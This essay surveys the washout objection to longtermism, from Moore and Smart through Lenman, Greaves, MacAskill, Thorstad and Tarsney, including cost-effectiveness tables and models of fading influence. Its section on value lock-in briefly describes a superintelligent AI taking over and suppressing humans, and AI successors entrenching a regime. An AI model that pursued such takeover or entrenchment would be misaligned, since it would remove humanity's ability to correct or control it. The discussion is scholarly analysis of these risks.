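# The washout argument: do the long-run effects of our actions fade into noise?

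## The worry about remote effects, 1903 to 2016

The washout argument is an objection to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of many present choices. Longtermists argue from how large the future could be. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill note in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) that humanity has more than 200,000 years to go if it lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species, and perhaps a billion before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Critics reply that the effects of present actions fade long before then, or become so unpredictable that the possible goods and harms balance. If the critics are right, nearer effects should decide how people act.

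Greaves and MacAskill, who defend longtermism, stated this objection precisely and named it the washing-out hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the expected difference in value between the available actions shrinks over time, fast enough that near-term effects make up most of the total. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible values, weighted by probability, so a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $500 has an expected value of 50 cents. This is an ex ante judgement, meaning that it uses only what someone can know when choosing. An ex post judgement is based on what actually happens, so the ticket is worth either $500 or nothing.

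A very long future doesn't help the longtermist's case if present choices have no expected effect on it. The case therefore depends on how fast effects fade. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected yearly benefit of a good deed halves every 20 years. About 3% of its total benefit then comes after the first century, however long humanity survives. If the benefit instead halves every 1,000 years, and humanity survives long enough to receive it, about 93% comes after the first century. So a longtermist can accept that effects fade, as long as some fade slowly.

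Three claims are easily confused. The first, which the philosopher David Thorstad calls rapid diminution, is that the effects soon become small, whether or not anybody can predict them. The second is that the effects stay large but the chooser has no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones, so they cancel in expectation. Either claim would make the washing-out hypothesis true. The third is that the chooser has reasons on both sides but cannot weigh them, and so cannot say even whether the effects cancel in expectation. This claim does not support the hypothesis, because it leaves the expected difference with no known size or sign. That is as much a problem for the critic who wants choices to rest on near-term effects as it is for the longtermist.

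### Moore's postulate and Smart's pond

The worry began long before longtermism, as a problem about everyday morality for consequentialists, who hold that the rightness of an action depends on how good its consequences are. In section 93 of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore observed that these consequences extend through an infinite future, while our causal knowledge covers only a short stretch of it. He thought no rational person would rely on a forecast that went "beyond a few centuries at most", and most people are content to have secured a balance of good over a few years, months or days. But acting on that near-term balance is rational only if there is some reason to believe that later consequences will not generally reverse it, and ignorance of the far future is not such a reason.

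Moore suggested a possible reason. As time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whichever action the person chose. The effects of any single action dwindle to "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area", whereas most things of great importance for good or evil are prominent and concentrated. In most cases, then, he thought the choice would make no important difference a hundred years later. He did not think he had proved this, which would require studying how time neutralises an event's effects. Without such a proof, he concluded, nobody has rational grounds for calling one action even probably right and another wrong.

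Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, reads Moore's remarks on forecasting as a concise statement of that challenge, while granting that this was not Moore's purpose. Tarsney distinguishes the claim that nobody has the power to make a lasting difference, even with full information, from the claim that nobody can tell which actions would make one. Both ideas appear in Moore, who proposes the lack of power as a solution to the problem of not being able to tell. If far effects dwindle, we can safely judge actions by their near effects. The claim that would rescue Moore's everyday morality would therefore also refute longtermism. Moore's forecasting horizon of a few centuries also looks generous today. Tarsney reports that studies comparing shorter and longer forecasts consistently find that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, and he knows of no data set for horizons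 beyond a century.

Seventy years after Moore, J. J. C. Smart introduced a lasting image in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He wrote that remote consequences soon dwindle to nothing, like "the furthermost ripples on a pond" after someone throws in a stone. He began to qualify this in the next paragraph. If Adam and Eve are deciding whether to have a child, they are choosing between the end of the human race and a limitless line of happy descendants, and the remote consequences of that choice do not get smaller. The same is true for someone who could end all human life. Smart called these "all or nothing" situations and exempted them from the postulate that remote consequences dwindle.

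Smart thought the postulate plausible for an ordinary couple, though he did not know how to prove it. He argued that ecological forces will determine the future size of the population, so if this couple has no remote descendants, other people will have more. This argument gives a mechanism by which effects shrink. But Smart then added that there is no reason to suppose one family's descendants would be happier than another's, which is an argument from ignorance and shows at most that the effects cancel in expectation. A few pages later he assumed that remote results become negligible "or such as to cancel one another out". The difference hardly mattered for his purposes, because he wanted to justify ignoring the far future and either claim would have let him do so.

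### Lenman and the question of who gets born

James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) made both claims much harder to take for granted. Derek Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes Lenman's best-known example at length. It is set around 100 BC in what is now southern Germany. A bandit named Richard has killed everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a compassionate whim. Angie turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman suggests that, by consequentialist standards, perhaps Richard should not have spared her.

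Angie is less unusual than she sounds. A person has two parents, four grandparents and so on, so something like 2 to the power of 100 lines of descent run from Angie's generation to Hitler, vastly more than the number of people then alive. Many of those lines must therefore pass through the same people, and Shiller notes that most people of Angie's era who had any descendants in the twentieth century were ancestors of Hitler. Sparing or killing almost any of them would have changed who was alive in 1933.

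Lenman's general argument depends on identity-affecting actions, his term for actions that change which people come to exist. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out the argument in steps. Such actions plausibly have massive and inscrutable effects as a rule. Many of the most serious moral choices are plainly of this kind, and a very large number of trivial choices help to bring such actions about. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. Lenman concluded that consequentialism fails as a moral theory, since a moral theory ought to guide action.

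One reply is that the conclusion does not follow even if people are clueless. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, argues that what fundamentally matters is a separate question from whether anyone can reliably track it. That seems right as a defence of consequentialism, but it does not help someone who has to choose. To make a choice, they need the remote effects to drop out of the comparison somehow.

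### Cancelling in fact and cancelling in expectation

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), asked exactly when long-run effects wash out. She began with actual consequences, and agreed with Lenman that these do not. Suppose someone pauses on the way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them are in slightly different places at each moment than they would have been, and they delay or hasten other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is overwhelmingly likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child goes on to do, and all its consequences, then depend partly on the decision to help. The number of people whose identity depends on that decision grows with each generation.

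The large effects don't actually cancel either. Greaves supports this with the theory of random walks. If someone repeatedly steps one unit forward or back on the toss of a fair coin, many of the steps cancel, but the expected distance from the start still grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 80 units after 10,000 steps and about 800 after a million. If good and bad effects accumulate this way, their sum drifts further from zero over time, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it ended up smaller than the value of helping one person cross the road. She concludes that the foreseeable effects point to the action with the better actual consequences only about half the time.

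Shiller has since tried to defend part of Moore's idea by assuming that the laws of nature leave the outcomes of many events to chance. Each action then has an enormous set of possible futures, and the sets for two routine actions should resemble each other, as two large random samples from one population do. In his model, one coin lands heads 98% of the time and another lands tails 98% of the time. Whenever a coin lands against its bias, the next toss uses the other coin. The hundredth toss matches the starting coin's bias a little under 51% of the time. Shiller admits that nobody knows whether the world contains such chances. He also accepts that some special actions set lasting trends, so his argument applies better to Richard's whim than to Smart's all-or-nothing cases.

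Greaves's own answer to Lenman needs no assumption about physics. Consider any unforeseeable event that might depend on the choice, such as the rise of a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. Every story in which helping the old lady leads to the dictator has an equally plausible counterpart in which not helping does. A reasonable person gives the two stories equal probability, so their contributions to the difference in expected value cancel. Remote effects of this kind therefore add nothing to that difference, even though the actual effects are huge. This is simple cluelessness, in which we don't know the remote effects and have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones.

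The weak point is the step from "no more reason" to "equal probability", known as the principle of indifference. The principle contradicts itself if it is applied without limits. Someone about to see a book of unknown colour has no evidence on whether it is red, which suggests that red has a probability of one half. They also have no evidence on which of n colours it is, which suggests that red has a probability of one in n. Lenman, like many philosophers of probability, rejected the principle for this reason. Greaves thinks that goes too far, because nearly everyone gives even odds to a coin they know nothing about, and medical statistics often start from prior probabilities that favour no hypothesis. She argues that some restricted versions of the principle must be true, even if nobody can yet state them, and that one clearly applies to the old lady. Elinor Mason's *Consequentialism and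 the Principle of Indifference* (2004) had made a weaker defence, that the principle has no independent justification but practical rationality of any kind, consequentialist or not, would collapse without it. Lenman's objection loses most of its force on either view, though Greaves relies on an intuition about particular cases, and a general rule would be better.

In an invented example, option A saves one more life now than option B, but centuries later it has an even chance of causing a million more deaths than B or a million fewer. Ex post, A turns out better by 1,000,001 lives or worse by 999,999, so the life saved now makes little difference. Ex ante, the remote outcomes cancel and A is better by exactly one life. If the good outcome instead has a probability of 50.01%, the remote effect adds 0.5001 × 1,000,000 − 0.4999 × 1,000,000 = 200 expected lives. At 49.99% it subtracts 200, and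 B becomes the better choice. The life saved now outweighs the remote effect only while the probability is within 0.00005 percentage points of 50%, so Greaves needs counterpart stories that match precisely.

The same contrast explains why Greaves and MacAskill dismiss, in a footnote, the ex post version of the washing-out hypothesis as false. If even a shopping trip changes who lives centuries from now, its actual effects do not wash out. But this does not support longtermism, because the shopper cannot use those effects to choose between shops. Longtermism, as they define it, concerns the value of options given the information available at the time. Only the ex ante version, on which the expected differences fade, could refute it, and they call that version much more plausible.

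### When the reasons do not match

Greaves thought that some cases differ from the old lady's. In these cases, which she called complex cluelessness, there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would tend to be substantially better than those of the other, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. The standard estimate of its cost-effectiveness counts the deaths of children under five that the nets avert. But saving children also changes the size of the population, because they survive, because they later have children of their own, and because lower child mortality affects birth rates. Together these effects may well be larger than the benefit to the child, and serious people disagree about whether a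 larger population is good or bad. Greaves also takes from Emily Clough the worry that health services funded by outsiders may weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. None of these arguments has an exact counterpart on the other side. The case that the world is overpopulated rests on different evidence from the case that it is underpopulated, and no sensible principle requires even odds whenever a dispute is unresolved. In the invented example, this would mean that the donor has some grounds for suspecting 50.01% and others for suspecting 49.99%.

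It is less clear how much this should trouble anyone, and Greaves herself is tentative about it. Choosing a degree, having children and giving up caffeine all meet her three conditions, yet most people make these decisions without paralysis. She explores whether a set of probabilities might describe the donor's state of mind better than a single probability, but she does not rule out another source for the discomfort. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

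Greaves and MacAskill accept that the washing-out hypothesis is true of some decisions, but they deny it for a society or a philanthropist with large sums to spend. Their example is funding research on the safety of artificial intelligence. This has an intended effect, and they find it too pessimistic to insist that such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. This is a good answer to simple cluelessness because it breaks the symmetry. It is a weaker answer to complex cluelessness, since bednets also have an intended effect, and the trouble came from their other effects. A longtermist needs an effect that lasts and whose direction is reasonably clear, so Greaves and MacAskill turn to persistent states, conditions that tend to continue for an extremely long time once the world has entered them.

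## Extinction and value lock-in as lasting exceptions, from 2019

Greaves and MacAskill first replied in a 2019 working paper, where they used the term "attractor states" for what they now call persistent states. They revised the paper in 2021, and it is now a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). The figures below come from the 2021 version.

Greaves and MacAskill picture history as a path through the space of all the states the world could be in at a single moment. A persistent state is a region of that space where the world, once there, tends to stay for a very long time. For an action to have a lasting effect in this way, there must be at least two such regions that differ greatly in value. The world must not yet be in either but might enter one in the foreseeable future, and people must be able to do something now that makes the better one more likely.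 Even a small, brief action can then have a lasting expected effect, because the difference between the two states lasts.

Human extinction nearly fits the recipe. Non-existence is certainly persistent, since humanity has almost no chance of evolving a second time. The other state is humanity's survival, and the world is already in it, whereas the recipe strictly calls for a world that is in neither state yet. This mismatch seems harmless, because lowering the chance of leaving a good state is as useful as raising the chance of entering one. But survival must also be persistent, and it is not very persistent if humanity is in serious danger of dying out, unless the danger is temporary.

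### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill compare bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, with several ways of protecting the future. They count only the nets' near-term benefit. They use three estimates of the expected number of future lives. The main one, 10²⁴, gives some weight to space settlement and conscious digital minds. A lower one, 10¹⁸, is the contribution from a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes ten billion lives per century for a million years on Earth and no chance of anything larger.

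The method is to estimate how much $100 lowers the probability of catastrophe and multiply that by the number of lives at stake. For asteroids, they use a 1-in-150-million chance that one more than 10 km wide hits the Earth in the next century. They assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining large asteroids, for at most $1.2 billion, would therefore lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 300 billion. For pandemics, they use a 1-in-22,000 risk of extinction over the century and suppose that spending $250 billion on health systems would remove 1% of that risk. For AI, they assume a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes.

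| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10²⁴ are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only AI safety beats bednets on the lowest estimate, though pandemic work comes close. NASA's earlier search for asteroids would also have beaten bednets, at 0.05 lives per $100, but astronomers have already done that cheaper part of the work.

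AI safety comes out ahead by a factor of 4,000, and it would still do so if its inputs were far too optimistic. To reverse the result, Greaves and MacAskill have to put the risk at 0.001% and suppose that $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, which gives 0.001 lives per $100. They call this combination unreasonable. But they also admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety, so both their inputs and their rejection of the pessimistic ones are judgements made in 2021.

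Estimates of the risk have since mostly risen. Greaves and MacAskill cited a 2018 survey of AI researchers with a median of 5%, then used 0.1% to be cautious. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a larger survey in 2023 again had a median of 5%, with a mean of 16.2%. Some current and former researchers at the leading companies give higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts it at about 50% with no stated time limit. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered the survey's question, but those models learned from human writing, so they add little independent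 evidence.

Using 5% instead of 0.1% would multiply every AI figure in the table by fifty. But these surveys don't estimate the other input, the share of the risk that a billion dollars removes. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill noted that the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it. Any growth in spending since then makes the next billion dollars less valuable, unless researchers have also learned to spend it better.

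### Does survival last?

Preventing extinction this century has a lasting effect only if humanity then survives for a long time. If a donor averts an asteroid impact in 2080 and a pandemic kills everyone in 2180, the donor has extended humanity's survival by one century. Tarsney would call the pandemic a nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether the original action succeeded.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* works this out with a simple model. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same probability of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth of value if r is 20% and 999 if r is 0.1%. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and the expected ones after it. The gain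 is the product of these two, which is f × v because r cancels. Eliminating this century's risk would therefore be worth one century of human life, whatever the value of r.

Thorstad challenges the many longtermists who believe both that the risk of extinction is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. But if every century is that dangerous, saving humanity from one danger saves it for only a few centuries.

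As an invented example, applying a constant risk of 1% per century to Greaves and MacAskill's figures leaves about 100 expected centuries, or 10¹² lives at ten billion per century. AI safety then saves about one life per $100, and pandemic preparedness about 0.0002. This makes pandemic preparedness far less cost-effective than bednets, while AI safety is still 40 times as cost-effective as bednets. At that level of risk, the expected yearly benefit of having prevented extinction halves about every 6,900 years, and at 20% per century it halves about every 310. The benefit still fades slowly compared with the effects of most human actions, but it is no longer astronomical.

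Growth in civilisation's value does not make reducing extinction risk enormously valuable unless the risk is also low. Thorstad considers a future in which value grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth century is a hundred times as valuable as this one. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half the value of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. With a risk of 0.2% per century, those figures become 50 and 49,950 times.

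Longtermists therefore need the danger to pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a species has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. The hypothesis that Thorstad names after this phrase is that risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If so, reducing risk now can regain a great deal of value. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the perils and someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the perils last two centuries, the cut is worth 16 present centuries when the later risk is 0.1% per century, and 160 when it is 0.01%. But if the perils last 20 centuries, those figures fall to 0.4 and 3, because humanity probably won't survive to reach the safe period.

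Greaves and MacAskill also seem to need such a drop in risk. Even their lowest estimate implies 10,000 more centuries, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.01% per century if the risk is constant. Yet they put the risk from AI alone at 0.1% for the coming century, a figure they consider highly conservative.

Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting the drop and finds none strong enough. Ord hopes humanity will grow wiser and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that many countries already contain 5% of the world's people, so uniting them would multiply the population each government protects by at most twenty. The hypothesis requires a much larger change.

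Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise reason in an economic model. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should move labour and research into safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for the hypothesis. His main objection is that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of risk, but the dangers that most worry pessimists come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, but each country would rather leave that spending to others.

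The remaining hope is space settlement. It would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a machine capable of controlling the whole Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". The distances between stars might give better protection, but that protection is many millennia away.

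These are good reasons not to count on the danger passing, but they don't make it certain that the danger will stay, and even a small chance of lasting safety adds a lot of expected value. Suppose there is a 99% probability that the risk stays at 1% per century and a 1% probability that it soon settles at 0.001%. The unlikely case adds 10¹³ expected lives, ten times as many as the likely one, and the estimate for AI safety spending rises to about 11 lives per $100. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, also thinks Thorstad has the weaker side of the argument about the expected size of the future, and cites a 2023 reply by Chappell as persuasive. The drawback of relying on a small chance of lasting safety is that most of the expected value then comes from a future that will probably never happen.

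In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill gives a further reason to discount the value of preventing human extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. If these civilisations would be about as good as ours, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it seemed. This correction is small compared with the disagreement about future risk, which can change the estimate by many orders of magnitude.

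Thorstad explicitly does not examine one way out of the perils, in which advanced AI might put civilisation under a single authority that could manage every other risk. This would help only if the authority itself lasted.

### How AI could make values last

Past rulers could not permanently control the future, because they died, their successors disagreed with them and their soldiers sometimes rebelled. Greaves and MacAskill describe how artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, could remove these limits. A superintelligent AI might improve its own design, take over and suppress humans because they threaten its goals. Or an authoritarian state might be the first to build a superintelligence and use it to dominate the world. AI police would prevent rebellions, and an AI army would never stage a coup. Before dying, the ruler could hand power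 to an AI successor that shared the ruler's ideology, could copy itself and would not age.

For a long time, the claim that such a regime could last had little detailed support. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this may be the most important century in history, conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". The fullest defence is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They define lock-in as happening when uncertainty about how a feature of the world will turn out in the long run falls sharply. A society can be locked in even if its rulers could still change it, as long as they almost certainly won't.

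Their argument begins with how values could be stored. Later generations have to guess what the founders who wrote a constitution would have thought about new problems, but an AI that had absorbed the founders' values could tell them. Computers can preserve such an AI almost perfectly. If they keep many copies and use the version that most copies agree on, the chance that random damage changes the result falls exponentially with the number of copies. Spreading the copies across the world protects them from local disasters.

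Keeping the AI loyal is harder, because its values may gradually change as it keeps learning. The institution could restart an untouched copy of the original whenever a difficult case arose. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The institution could also take a majority vote among copies with different experiences. As a last resort, it could halt philosophy and technological progress so that nothing new ever came up. If it had no military rival at the start, it could use surveillance to prevent one from emerging.

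Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid. They are less sure about loyalty, since nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably with chosen values. They are especially confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth if it accepted stagnation, and they think it more likely than not that one could last a trillion years unless aliens intervene. These claims are mainly about what is possible, not whether anyone would do it. They also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If that is right, immortal rulers would not be enough, and a lasting regime would depend mostly on the loyal army and the absence of rivals.

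Even some longtermists saw lock-in as a narrow exception. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, thought that existential risks escape the usual doubts about influencing the far future because each has a clear lock-in mechanism, whereas most other ways of improving it depend on more speculative reasoning. MacAskill tries to widen the exception in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, with examples that don't require a dictator. Two countries could have AI enforce a treaty between them indefinitely. A generation that could design its successors' preferences might pass on its moral views without meaning to oppress anyone. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first may keep them. MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through events other than extinction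 or AI takeover.

MacAskill also argues that lock-in could begin before the technology for permanent control exists. A government secure for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". To use invented numbers, if each period is twice as long as the last and a regime has a 90% chance of surviving each one, about 35% of such regimes would last 10,000 years and about 17% would last a million. Under a constant yearly risk, by contrast, a regime with a 35% chance of lasting 10,000 years would have practically no chance of lasting a million. The example assumes that the odds stay at 90% even when a period lasts hundreds of thousands of years, which is the point in dispute. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, among others, doubts that anything so durable is likely.

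*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models mathematically how values could lock in without anyone seizing power. In the model, institutions influence users, users influence AI systems, and AI systems influence institutions. Each round can slow the change in values further, and a population can converge on a consensus that is worse for most of the groups within it. Values that the developer builds into the AI systems add a steady pull towards the centre. The model makes lock-in easier to imagine in an ordinary society, but a slowdown can be hard to escape without lasting anywhere near a million years.

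### Lock-in and people who will never be born

The asteroid and pandemic figures depend on counting every life that never begins as a loss, which many people reject. On a person-affecting view, roughly, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and the absence of future generations isn't worse for anyone. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but most of the 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ lives would no longer count as losses. Someone who expects future lives to be bad on balance might prefer that they never begin.

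Lock-in avoids both objections because a large population exists whichever values prevail, and the values affect only how well those lives go. Thornley therefore says in *Summary*, a short guide to Greaves and MacAskill's paper, that lowering the chance of a future full of bad lives matters on all plausible moral views. In some takeover scenarios almost the whole population would be AIs, so the argument then depends on whether AIs can have lives that matter morally. Greaves and MacAskill think they probably can.

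The word "plausible" excludes some person-affecting views. The choice of regime, like Lenman's identity-affecting actions, changes who is born. On narrow person-affecting views, the two futures therefore cannot be compared, and Greaves and MacAskill reject those views for that reason. Wider versions pair members of the two populations and compare their well-being, with the expected result that the happier future is better.

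People who want to prevent a bad lock-in also have to judge which lasting civilisation would be better. MacAskill points out that anyone who thinks such judgements are hopeless cannot treat AI takeover as a special case alongside extinction, because the AIs would probably build a civilisation of their own. He sees no strong reason for someone to be confident that an AI civilisation would be worse than ours but have no idea whether American or Chinese dominance would be better. The AI safety figure is the only one in the table to beat bednets on the lowest estimate, but without some confidence that an AI civilisation would be worse, it shrinks to cover only the risk that AI leaves no civilisation at all.

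## Models and measurements of how influence fades, 2019 to 2023

Greaves and MacAskill's estimates multiply a small change in the probability of catastrophe by a fixed number of future lives. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney instead models the benefit as shrinking each year and calculates how slowly it must shrink for a longtermist donation to beat a conventional one.

Tarsney studies attempts to put the world into a better state that lasts. Their expected value depends on four factors. Importance is how much better the state is, at any given time, than the alternative. Tractability is how far people can raise the probability of reaching it. Persistence is how long the world would stay in the state. Complement persistence is how long the world would otherwise have stayed out of it. If a campaigner wins a law that parliament would have passed ten years later anyway, the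 campaign has made ten years' difference, even if the law lasts for centuries.

Nullifying events can therefore end the difference a donor makes in two ways. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the donor saved. Or, had the donor failed, another species or an alien civilisation might eventually have taken humanity's place. Tarsney uses r for the expected number of events of both kinds per year.

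If r is constant, the chance that no nullifying event occurs in a short interval Δt is 1 − rΔt. Multiplying these chances over t years gives a result that approaches e^(−rt) as the intervals get shorter. A benefit t years away counts only if no nullifying event comes first, so its expected value is its full value times e^(−rt). Economists' discount factors have the same form, although Tarsney gives later lives the same weight as earlier ones. When r is 1 in 1,000 per year, the expected value of a benefit 1,000 years away is 37% of its full value, and at 10,000 years it is about 0.005%.

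### If humanity stays on Earth

Tarsney compares two grants of $1 million. One goes to public health in poor countries, where it saves about 333 lives and adds 10,000 years of healthy life. Tarsney uses this benefit as the benchmark, worth one unit of value. The other grant goes to reducing existential risk, for example through research on new pathogens. Tarsney counts only its benefits more than 1,000 years from now, when any "time of perils" may have passed.

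To estimate the second grant's effect, Tarsney assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else. That would take about 10¹⁶ hours of work, and $1 million buys 20,000 hours. The grant's proportional contribution is to raise the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which Tarsney calls p. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because the first money spent on a neglected problem should achieve more than the average. Tarsney notes that another published estimate implies a p of 10⁻⁷, five million times higher.

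If the Earth continues to produce 6 billion years of healthy life, or 6 × 10⁵ units, each year, the expected benefit in the first year that counts is p times that, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ units. Adding up e^(−rt) over all later years gives 1/r, which is also the average wait for a nullifying event, so the grant is worth about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ / r units. It beats the health grant only if r is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per year, which means nullifying events are more than 80 million years apart on average. Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may exceed this threshold by itself. Even if r were zero, the grant would be worth only six units, because the model ends after 500 million years, when the Sun may have made the Earth uninhabitable.

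But the threshold depends heavily on the other inputs. If p is 10⁻¹⁰ and the future produces 100 times as much value each year, the grant is worth 0.006 / r units and the threshold rises to 0.006 per year. A donor who expected a 45% chance of a nullifying event in every century could then still prefer the longtermist grant. These inputs seem no less reasonable than the first set, so the Earth-only model doesn't settle the dispute.

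### If humanity settles other stars

In Tarsney's second model, people start settling other star systems 1,000 years from now and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports an average of 300 million people. The settled volume grows with the cube of time, so humanity would have about 90 stars after 1,000 years of expansion and about 90,000 after 10,000.

While the expansion stays inside the Milky Way, the value of the grant is roughly 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / r⁴ units, plus a small contribution from Earth. The fourth power comes from adding up t³e^(−rt) over time, which gives 6/r⁴. In this model, making nullifying events ten times rarer multiplies the value by 10,000, compared with ten in the Earth-only model. The longtermist grant is worth more than the alternative if r is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century.

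| Nullifying events per year (r) | Value of the grant, Earth only | Value with space settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 449 billion |

(The health grant is worth 1 in every row.)

When r is 1 in 100,000, about 99% of the grant's value arrives in the first million of the 100 trillion years the model covers. Tarsney suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions. The model also gives a stronger case for preventing extinction than for reforming institutions or values, because opponents can reverse a reform and later generations might have made it anyway. That argument weakens if the lock-in Finnveden and colleagues describe is feasible.

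Both models assume that a surviving civilisation remains better than none. Tarsney considers that civilisations might instead last but wander between good and bad conditions, so that saving one might have an expected value near zero. Tarsney doubts this, because the good and bad periods would have to balance almost exactly. That is a reason to doubt that the value is exactly zero, but the value could still be either positive or negative.

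### Why uncertainty helps the longtermist

Nobody knows r. Tarsney is fairly confident that it is below 1 in 100 per year, but sees no clear reason to rule out values as low as 10⁻²⁰. Calculating expected value therefore requires averaging e^(−rt) over the possible rates, which is different from averaging the rates first or putting a single middling rate into the formula.

Suppose someone is 99% sure that r is 1 in 1,000 and gives a 1% chance to 1 in a million. They should expect about 1% of a benefit's value to remain after 10,000 years, with nearly all of it coming from the unlikely low rate. Using the weighted average of the two rates, which is close to 1 in 1,000, would give about 0.005%, which is 200 times too small. A civilisation that has survived 10,000 years has probably faced a low rate all along, so the rate to expect afterwards is lower too. In the space model, this person should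 value the grant at about 470,000 units, despite being 99% sure that the right figure is 0.00034.

Tarsney uses this effect to set a lower bound on the grant's expected value. Tarsney argues that even a sceptic should give a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 to space settlement and, if settlement happens, at least 1 in 1,000 to an r of no more than 1 in a million. The sceptic should also give at least 1 in 100 to settlement at 80% of the speed of light, and at least 1 in a million to civilisations that use the energy of each star to run simulated minds, with as much happiness as 10²⁵ people. With these probabilities, the expected value is at least 1.6 × 10¹¹ units.

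Almost all of that bound comes from cases that combine simulated minds with a low r, which have a probability of one in a trillion. One anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that the probabilities for simulated minds and very fast travel might be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't prove it. A less exotic and more persuasive calculation uses only the first two probabilities, with slow travel and ordinary human populations, and the grant is still worth 47 times the health grant.

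### The price is fanaticism

Tarsney is uneasy about winning the argument through fanaticism, which means letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide a choice. Many people think expected value is a poor guide in such cases. Tarsney's rough test is to remove the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and see how much must be removed before the preferred option changes. With pessimistic inputs, the longtermist's advantage might depend on outcomes with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. If p is 10⁻⁷ and the favourable assumptions about space are each more likely than not, that probability might be 10⁻⁸ or more.

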